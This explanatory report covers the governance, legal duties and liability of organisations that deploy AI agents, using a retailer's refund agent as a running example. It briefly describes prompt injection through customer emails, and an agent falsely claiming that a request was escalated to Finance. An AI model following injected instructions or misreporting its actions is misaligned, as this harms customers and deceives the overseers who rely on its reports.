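# Governance and safety obligations for AI agents deployed in organisations with real data and customers

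## What an AI agent does inside an organisation, and who is responsible for it

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. While a simple chatbot answers a question about an order, an agent can look the order up, change it, refund it and email the customer, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Companies and public bodies now use agents for insurance claims, expenses, IT support and customer service. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, gives the example of the insurer Allianz, which uses seven agents together on claims for spoiled food.

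A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent with its own data, staff or customers. A provider is a company that builds or sells the model or agent that a deployer uses. A laboratory testing a model can usually reset the test environment after a failure, but a deployer often cannot undo an agent's mistake once a customer has read an email or money has been sent.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text, such as a plan, a reply, or a request to use other software. Standing instructions set out the agent's role and the policy it has to follow, and memory carries over information from earlier in the conversation or from past ones. Tools are functions the agent can call to act on other systems, for example to query a database or make a payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates data tools, which fetch information,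 from action tools, which change a record or send a message. Permissions determine what the agent may do with each tool (it may be allowed to read an address but not edit it), and logs record what the agent did.

The agent runs as a loop. The surrounding software passes the model the conversation so far, and the model outputs either a reply or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when the run hits an error or a cap on the number of turns.

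So the model never touches the payment system. It produces a request, which ordinary software can check before carrying it out. A runtime rule is one that software enforces while the agent works, whatever the model decides. Written instructions are weaker because a model can misread or lose track of them. For that reason, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises deployers to block an agent's access to a tool outright rather than rely on a prompt telling the agent not to use it.

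### One refund, step by step

A retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent can read customer and order records, issue refunds of up to £100, and email customers. Larger refunds need human approval, meaning a named person must accept the action before the agent carries it out.

A customer writes in asking for a refund on a £60 coat that arrived 38 days ago. The steps below largely follow the written retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for agents that talk to customers.

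1. The agent finds her account from her email address, or from her name and postcode, even if she has already supplied an account number. From here on it serves only her and refuses requests about anyone else's account.
2. It calls a data tool and reads the order.
3. It reads the returns policy and compares the dates. Suppose the retailer has just extended its returns window from 30 days to 45. The coat now qualifies, and an agent working from the old text would wrongly turn her down. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) builds this very change into one of its test tasks.
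4. It tells her what it is about to do (£60, back to the card she paid with) and waits for an explicit yes.
5. It calls the refund tool. The surrounding software compares the amount with the £100 limit and passes the request to the payment system. That system may answer only that the refund is processing, so the agent has to look again later to see whether the payment completed or failed.
6. It emails her the outcome.

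Throughout, the software writes an audit trail, a protected record of what the agent did, on what data and under whose authority. If she had asked for a £400 refund on a sofa, the agent would have stopped before step 5 and waited for a member of staff. The version of the retail policy in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) requires the agent to transfer the customer to a human when its tools can't handle a request, and only then.

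### Action-space and autonomy

How much such an agent can do depends on two separate settings, its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is the set of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without a person's instruction or approval. If the retailer adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, the agent's action-space grows but its autonomy doesn't change. If the retailer drops the approval step for large refunds, the agent gains autonomy while its tools stay the same.

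An agent can have a great deal of autonomy even if it can take very few actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can limit it however capable the model becomes. Least privilege limits the range of actions by giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it, so an agent that handles refunds would have no access to the payroll database.

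IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues' five.

| Level | What the person does | On the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | An employee accepts each lookup, refund and email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time | An employee accepts every refund and can step into the conversation |
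| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as payments above a set amount | Refunds up to £100 go straight through; larger ones wait |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | Every refund goes through, and someone reads a sample of the logs |

The term "operator" is used in two different ways. Feng and colleagues use it for the human at the lowest level of agent autonomy. In the DRCF paper, it means a fairly independent agent that completes a bounded piece of work from end to end once a person has authorised it. The DRCF judged in March 2026 that most practical deployments were at that tier or the one below, where the agent proposes steps and the user carries them out. The refund agent is an operator in the DRCF's sense.

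A deployer can give an agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, handed its internal IT requests to an agent and graded them by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. By the company's own account in IMDA's framework, about 60% of tickets (password resets and the like) run with no engineer involved, 30% wait for an engineer to sign off, and the remaining 10%, which include security changes, stay with people. Much of this grading depends on reversibility. A password reset is easy to redo, but a refund is hard to recover from someone's bank account, so the retailer has less room to let its agent act alone.

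Adding approvals does not reliably add safety, because people tend to accept a machine's proposals without checking them, which is known as automation bias. An employee who has approved two hundred sound refunds in a row will probably not read the next one closely.

### Five kinds of harm

IMDA sorts the damage an agent can do into five kinds, and the refund desk can produce all of them.

The most straightforward failure is a wrong action, such as refunding the wrong item or refusing a coat return because the agent used last month's policy. Some of these errors leave no trace in the conversation. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of 555 simulated business tasks from the software company Salesforce, describes an agent that put a $15.50 checkout through twice. Its reply, its tool calls and their order all passed inspection. The error was visible only in the customer's loyalty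 balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Across the sixteen systems tested, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the task as a whole, about a tenth of the runs with a reply to grade. A retailer that reviews only its chat transcripts would miss failures like the doubled checkout, so it has to compare what the agent wrote with the records.

An action is unauthorised if it falls outside the agent's authority, even if it is a good idea. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support desk where the agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but anything larger needs approval from Finance, which has not been given. When a customer demands far more, the agent would be wrong to promise the refund, or to claim that the request has gone to Finance when nobody has sent it. The £100 limit on the retailer's refund tool would not prevent either reply,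 because the agent writes to the customer with its email tool. A deployer that sees the payment tool as the dangerous one can overlook this risk.

Unfairness is hard to see in a single decision. If the retailer lets the agent decide when to give goodwill credits, the agent might give them more readily to customers who write fluent, confident English. Each decision would look defensible, and someone would notice the pattern only by comparing many decisions across groups of customers.

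An agent can cause a data breach without an attacker. For example, if two customers share a name, the agent might open the wrong account and send one of them the other's address and order history. IMDA counts wrongful changes to sensitive data as breaches as well as leaks, so altering the wrong customer's record is also a breach.

The last kind is disruption of connected systems. If the payment system is slow, for example, an agent might keep resubmitting requests until the checkout stalls for everyone else. Speed makes all five kinds worse, since an agent that has misread the returns policy will misapply it to every customer until somebody notices.

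Outsiders cause some of these harms deliberately. In prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. A refund agent is exposed to this because it reads emails from strangers. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists leaks of private data and unintended actions among the results of prompt injection.

### The parties, and who answers for the agent

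At least six parties are involved in the refund desk or could be harmed by it. The model provider trains the language model and sells access to it. The agent vendor adds instructions, tools and controls, and sells the result as a refund product. The retailer is the deployer. Its employees write the returns policy, approve large refunds and read the logs. The customer deals with the agent but did not choose it. The outsider has no legitimate part in the exchange but tries to steer the agent. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a retailer builds its own agent. Customers may also start sending their own personal agents, which the UK regulators addressed in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

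The deployer is responsible to the customer for what its agent does. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) states this most directly in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which says that a business is responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. IMDA likewise holds that deployers remain accountable, and the DRCF paper holds that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. The CMA is an enforcement body explaining UK consumer law, IMDA is recommending good practice, and the DRCF paper expressly disclaims any statement of policy, so none of the three is a ruling. But all three hold the deployer responsible, and only the deployer has both the customer relationship and the power to switch the agent off.

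The retailer may be held responsible for software it cannot inspect. IMDA advises settling security, performance and data protection in the contract, asking the vendor for logs of tool calls, and restricting what the agent can reach if the vendor cannot supply those logs. Inside the organisation, it suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may do, product teams build, test and monitor them, security staff look for weaknesses, and the employees who use them report faults.

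### Safety, security and accountability

The deployer has three kinds of obligation. Safety is the duty to avoid harm, including when everyone involved acts in good faith. Security is the duty to resist misuse. Accountability is the duty to be able to identify who authorised what, and to correct what goes wrong.

Suppose an agent sends a refund to the wrong account. The retailer has a safety problem if the agent confused two customers with the same name, and a security problem if text hidden in an email steered it. Whatever the cause, the retailer has failed on accountability if it cannot find out which of these happened, who set the agent's limit, or how to get the money to the right person. The DRCF paper describes a less visible accountability failure, in which a customer may find it difficult to contest an agent's decision to deny a refund.

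Caution alone does not fulfil the duty of safety. An agent that never overpays but also never gets the £60 to the woman with the coat has still failed her. On CRM-Agent-Bench tasks with explicit prohibitions, Banerjee and colleagues found that the systems obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met every task requirement in only 66.8%.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Statutes and court decisions establish what a deployer must do and who pays when it fails, but they provide little evidence of whether a given control works. Frameworks from governments and standards bodies record what these organisations consider good practice, often before anyone has tested it. A technical design shows how a control could work, and what it would guarantee if engineers built it correctly and nobody bypassed it.

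Experiments can isolate causes because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Many are research evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do, usually without real customers or live data. In CRM-Agent-Bench, every record is synthetic and a language model plays the customer. The systems' success rates ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%. Readers can use these rates to compare the systems on those tasks, but not to estimate how many real refunds go wrong.

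Field studies and surveys are closer to how agents are used in practice, but they depend on what organisations measure and are willing to admit. An incident report proves that a failure can happen, but not how often, because nobody reports the refunds that went through properly and companies have reasons not to disclose the ones that didn't. Audits are meant to provide assurance, which is evidence that a particular deployed system meets stated requirements. Of all these kinds of evidence, an audit is the closest to what the retailer's customers would want to know, but it covers the system only as it was when the auditor examined it, and a new model or a reworded returns policy can make it out of date.

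## What the law requires of the deployer, and who pays for harm

The UK has no statute on AI agents, so its regulators apply the laws they already enforce. The four regulators in the DRCF are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (still known as the ICO) and Ofcom, the communications regulator. On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement on how existing law applies to agents. They hold, as the DRCF had already said in March, that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation behind it. A single agent may concern all four regulators. *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, highlights the DRCF's example of a retail assistant that raises concerns for each of them.

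The October statement covers personal agents, which shop, book or pay on a consumer's behalf. The CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026 is more useful for a retailer's own refund agent. The CMA expects a business to tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions, to test the agent before release, and to fix problems quickly, especially where the agent deals with large numbers of people or vulnerable people. In a worked example about a refund agent, the CMA says someone with suitable experience should regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers and check that it applies the right time limits, including any extended returns period. An agent still using last month's 30-day window would have almost exactly the problem the CMA describes.

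The guidance also calls for "a human in the loop", but its refund example requires only regular review, not human approval of every decision. A retailer that lets refunds under £100 through without prior approval and reads a decent sample of them probably complies.

RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The underlying consumer law is binding, and since April 2025 the CMA has been able to rule on breaches without going to court and fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026), written for the CMA, counts 20 investigations under these powers, with more than £11.8 million in fines and £2.3 million in redress since April 2026. The targets include an airline, a parking company and a driving school. The CMA is clearly using its powers, but these totals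 don't show that it has used them in a case involving an AI agent.

Firms that handle money or credit also answer to the FCA, which published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks that creates and how to control them in real time. It must also still follow the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm and to support them in pursuing their financial goals. Whether a business needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the business calls itself a technology provider, so the retailer might need the FCA's permission if the refund agent started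 arranging instalment credit for customers.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents to deal with them. A firm has to work out how it will recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, and whether to accept payments the agent instructs. Public bodies face the same problem with less guidance. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, knew of no senior figure in the UK government who had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens.

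The ICO is moving towards rules specific to agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). At the same time, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence that will shape guidance and a statutory code (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts have to take a statutory code into account where it is relevant.

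### The EU AI Act

The EU has a general statute on AI, the AI Act of 2024. It applies to deployers based in the EU, and to those elsewhere if the system's output is used there, so a British retailer with customers in Dublin has to think about it. (The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which a live refund desk is not.)

Most of the deployer's duties under the Act arise only if the system is "high-risk", which depends mainly on its use. An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring and managing workers, judging whether someone is creditworthy, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits. Giving customers refunds is not on the list, so the high-risk rules don't cover many customer-service agents, however much autonomy they have or money they move. An agent that decides benefit claims for a public body is covered, even if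 it runs on the same model.

A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, so an employee who can only approve the system's outputs would not qualify. The Act also requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must monitor the system, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

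The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start of these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

It does not move the duty to let people know that they are dealing with AI, which took effect on 2 August 2026 and also covers ordinary customer-service agents. The Act puts this duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can tell, unless it is obvious. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who has an AI system developed and puts it into service under their own name, so a retailer that builds "Ask Rosie" on a bought model is Rosie's provider and must meet the duty itself.

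A deployer also takes on the much longer list of duties for providers of high-risk systems if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the new use is high-risk. With an agent, it is easy to make this last change by accident. Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent a new tool for deciding which customers may pay in instalments. The technical change is small, but the retailer may have legally become the provider of a credit-scoring system.

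Srinivasan (2026) reports the criticism that splitting duties between provider and deployer leaves gaps when an agent behaves at runtime in ways nobody anticipated in the original design. The Act ties duties to a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose agent with a dozen tools may not have a clearly defined one.

### Data protection

Data protection law applies fully to the refund agent because the agent reads names, addresses and orders. The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are very similar. Both distinguish the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller. The agent vendor is usually its processor, and the model provider is usually a further processor working for the vendor. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control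 AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells small firms that the business using the tool is responsible and that, for the most part, the company that built it is not.

The retailer needs a written contract with its vendor. The vendor has to act only on the retailer's documented instructions, keep the data secure, get permission before passing it to other processors, help with customers' requests about their data, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the vendor uses customers' conversations to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

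The law requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art, but does not prescribe particular controls. It separately requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need. Together these requirements come close to making least privilege a legal duty, since it would be hard to justify giving a refund agent access to every customer's full history. A breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. A retailer without a usable audit trail will struggle to prove that its measures were.

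The rules on automated decisions apply when an organisation makes a decision without meaningful human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In the EU, the deployer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The UK loosened its rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows such decisions more generally but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. Under the UK rules, the organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them contest it, and provide a human review. An employee who accepts whatever the agent proposes is not meaningfully involved, so adding one doesn't exempt a decision from these rules.

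Refusing a refund on a £60 coat probably isn't significant enough, but closing a customer's account for suspected refund fraud might well be. EU law also gives the customer a right to an explanation. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so a printout of the algorithm would not be enough.

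When something goes wrong, several laws require the deployer to report it, each with its own trigger.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and EU GDPR | Any controller, to the data protection regulator | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems, to the provider and the authorities | A serious incident, such as grave harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights | Immediately, once the high-risk duties start |
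| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms, to their regulator | A major IT incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as online marketplaces | A significant security incident | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 |
| California's breach law | Businesses holding Californians' data, to the people affected | An outsider acquires listed data, such as a name with a social security number | 30 days after discovery |

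These triggers apply whether an agent or a person made the mistake, but none of them covers the most ordinary failure, an agent wrongly refusing a few thousand refunds.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used that power against a deployer that relied on a supplier's AI. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, so that staff followed and accused innocent customers. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The same legal theory would apply to AI agents, though this case did not involve one.

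Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has refused to treat agents as independent actors. In *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie describes a wider trend in the same direction, with the people and companies behind an agent generally held accountable. The firm also reports that a presidential order of June 2026 told the Justice Department to prioritise cases against bad actors who use agents. That order concerns deliberate wrongdoing, so it matters little to a retailer whose agent makes mistakes.

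State law is more specific. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shared the fault, so the law does not impose strict liability. Under a similar Utah rule, in force since 2024, a business that breaks consumer protection law cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Utah also requires a business to disclose that a customer is talking to AI if the customer clearly asks.

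Colorado's law is better known, but it was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The legislature passed a broad act on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new act covers automated decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, so, like the EU's high-risk rules, it would mostly not apply to a refund desk.

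Congress has bills on AI agents but has not passed any of them. One is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes as a federal framework for consumer-facing agents.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The case that lawyers cite most often on who pays for harm is a small dispute between Jake Moffatt and Air Canada. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, a customer could travel first and then apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the opposite policy, under which the airline would not apply the fare after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted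 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it in February 2024 as negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should know that one page was accurate and another wasn't. It ordered the airline to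 pay $650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

The decision binds no other court, and the chatbot only answered questions, without handling bookings. But if a company is liable for what its software tells a customer, it is hard to see how it could avoid liability for a refund the software refuses. In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

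### Why the law of agency only partly fits

Under existing agency law, a principal is bound by what its agent does within the authority it was given, and often by what the agent only appeared to have authority to do. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The CMA reaches the same result for AI agents by comparing them to employees.

The law can't apply all the rules on employers' liability to AI agents, because software is not a person. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* notes that in most jurisdictions only a legal person can be liable. An employer's liability for an employee normally depends on the employee having committed a wrong. An AI agent can't commit a wrong in the legal sense, so an injured person has to show that the company itself was careless or persuade a court to treat the agent's act as the company's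 own, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

Contracts made by software raise fewer legal problems. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform act under which software can form a binding contract even if no human knew about or reviewed its actions. It is harder to decide whether a party knew about a mistake when software made the contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold a cryptocurrency at about 250 times its market price, and the buyer's side argued that the seller must have known this was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind, which made sense because the program always did the same thing with the same inputs. Nobody writes a language model's refund decisions in advance, so a court may have no such state of mind to examine.

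Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) extends the comparison with human agents and finds the same problems in both cases: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, may not be loyal, and may pass work on to others. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make opaque decisions at great speed and scale. For example, a retailer's employees have a reason to follow the returns policy because they can be dismissed for ignoring it, but there is no equivalent deterrent for software. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that earlier research started from principal-agent theory but did not systematically examine how existing liability law handles these relationships.

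I don't think these doctrinal problems matter much for the refund desk, because the retailer's own duties to its customer already settle most questions of liability.

Agency law matters more for the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed in 2024 against Workday, which sells hiring software. Employers had delegated applicant screening to Workday, and the court accepted that this could make the company their agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable, but it suggests that a vendor doing a deployer's work may share the deployer's liability.

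### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person.

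The directive fills a gap for physical harm but does little for customers whose refunds an agent mishandles. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, and its preamble says that an infringement of privacy alone does not trigger liability. So neither a wrongly refused refund nor a leaked address would normally support a claim under the directive, but an agent wiping a customer's stored family photographs could.

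The defendant is normally the manufacturer, which here means the vendor or the developer of a defective component. A deployer can be treated as the manufacturer if it sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it. The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's own law governs those claims.

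### Contracts between vendor and deployer

The customer usually claims against the retailer, and the retailer's contract with the vendor largely determines whether it can recover the loss. Software vendors' standard terms commonly disclaim the accuracy of outputs, exclude indirect losses, and cap what the vendor will pay, often at a year's fees.

Suppose the retailer pays £2,000 a month for its refund agent, and a fault in the product makes the agent refuse 3,000 valid refunds of £60 each. The retailer owes its customers £180,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, the retailer can recover at most £24,000 from the vendor, even if the fault was entirely the vendor's. The retailer would still have most of the £180,000 because it never paid the refunds, so its true loss may be smaller, but it also has to pay for finding the customers, correcting the records and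 dealing with the regulator.

A deployer can negotiate for a higher cap on the vendor's liability for data breaches, a warranty that the agent will follow configured limits, and prompt notice when the vendor changes the model. A small retailer may get none of these. English law lets a court strike down an unreasonable limit on liability in a vendor's standard terms, though judges are reluctant to do so when both parties are businesses.

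Claims outside the contract are also possible. FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II*, another law firm's note, predicts that deployers and others will argue that vendors failed to warn them about the foreseeable risks of autonomous operation. It also predicts that negligence will become a dominant theory, with courts asking whether companies took reasonable care, including in choosing a vendor. The deployer's records of how it chose and tested the product would then be important evidence for or against it.

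Regulators can also fine vendors. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million, its first fine on a processor, after hackers got in through an account that lacked multi-factor authentication.

### Whether existing law is enough

Ferguson, Nevinson and the CMA all hold that existing laws cover agents. The decided cases mostly support them. Air Canada, Google and Rite Aid each had to answer for an AI system in cases that didn't require a statute about agents. A practical argument also supports this view. If a company could blame its software, it would have a reason to give the software more autonomy and monitor it less.

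Others find the law incomplete. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that important liability gaps remain, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies liable for what their systems do. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, a Solicitors Journal article by a lawyer and an AI researcher, attributes the problem to rules on authority, negligence and consent that assume a person made a decision. Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents*, starts with a related problem, that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what these systems will do. This matters because negligence generally depends on what a defendant could have foreseen.

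The two sides are partly talking about different victims. The woman with the coat can claim against the retailer because she has a contract with it. A courier might have no such contract. If the agent overloads the courier's booking system while tracing a missing parcel and shuts it down for a day, the courier has to prove that the retailer was careless, and courts are often reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss. Its claim against the model developer is weaker still. The developer can answer that the retailer chose the tools and set the limits, and the courier would have to identify a fault in a model whose behaviour even its makers cannot fully explain. California's AB 316 doesn't solve this, since defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

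On the morning of 8 October, Neely argued that most harms from agents already fall under existing law. By that evening, the ICO had acknowledged that current methods of training large models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and that it was raising the limits of the law with the government. That difficulty lies with the developers. By the end of the day, Neely still advised naming an accountable owner for every agent, but conceded that existing rules would not settle every hard case.

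The sceptics are therefore right about developers and strangers, and the regulators are right about most customers of most deployers. The gaps matter more in the American debate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. A policy that relies on lawsuits needs someone to be liable. Srinivasan proposes requiring infrastructure for tracing an agent's actions before courts have to improvise. This would help under either view, because a claimant who cannot find out what happened will lose even if the law is good.

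### A refused refund

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses the customer's £60 coat on day 38 of the retailer's 45-day returns window.

In Britain, her statutory right to cancel an online purchase ended 14 days after delivery, so unless the coat is faulty, she depends on the retailer's own policy. If the 45-day window was part of her contract, the refusal is a breach and the retailer owes her £60. If the retailer announced the window only after she bought the coat, her contract claim is weaker. She would do better to argue that the retailer publicly offered 45 days and then misinformed her about it, which consumer law can treat as a misleading practice. If the coat is faulty, the 30-day right to reject it outright has passed, but she could still demand a repair or replacement, and an agent that told her she had no rights would be misstating the law.

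The retailer cannot defend itself by blaming the agent. It may recover some money from the vendor if the vendor failed to install a policy update, but not if the retailer's own staff forgot to supply one. The model developer almost certainly pays nothing. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply, and no incident-reporting deadline starts.

She may not sue over £60. But if the agent made the same mistake with thousands of customers, the CMA could fine the retailer and order it to compensate them, which is the larger legal risk.

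### A leaked address

If the agent confuses two customers with the same name and emails one of them the other's details, including her address, the retailer has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the ICO, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It has to record the breach either way. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customer whose details it leaked, and do so without undue delay. The retailer may not know how serious the risk is, because a leaked address that may only be a nuisance to most people may be a serious danger to someone hiding from a violent ex-partner.

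The agent may well not notice that it has emailed the wrong person, though an employee sometimes would, so the retailer could first hear of the leak from the recipient. If the vendor finds out first, it must tell the retailer without undue delay. The 72 hours start when the retailer becomes aware of the breach, but the retailer can't safely rely on ignorance, because its duty to keep data secure includes being able to detect a breach.

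The woman can claim compensation, including for distress. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The Court of Appeal in England held that such claims need not meet a threshold of seriousness, although a fear of misuse must be well founded. The retailer would normally pay her. It could recover a share from the vendor if the vendor had broken its own data protection duties, or claim under their contract if the product had mixed up the accounts.

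California's breach law would probably not require notice of the same leak, because it does not cover a name with an address and a list of coats.

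## Governance frameworks that governments and standards bodies have published

The law requires the retailer to take reasonable care and keep customers' data secure, but mostly leaves the retailer to work out what that means for an AI agent. Governments, standards bodies and professional associations have tried to explain this in voluntary frameworks. A court or regulator deciding whether the retailer was careful might well still compare its controls with their recommendations.

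OpenAI published many of the ideas in these frameworks in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from December 2023, when few organisations used agents. It suggested checking that an agent suits its task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for important ones, setting cautious defaults, making its activity readable to people, monitoring it automatically, making it traceable to a responsible party, and keeping the ability to shut it down. Later frameworks mostly turn these practices into more specific advice.

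### Singapore's framework

Singapore probably has the most detailed government guidance for deployers. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to a statement from her department, MDDI (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version added a discussion of risks from several agents working together, more ways to counter automation bias, and 14 case studies, nearly all from companies.

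The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought. It has four parts: assessing and limiting risk in advance, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. IMDA treats these as a cycle, so a deployer that finds a problem during monitoring should return to its risk assessment.

### Assessing and limiting risk

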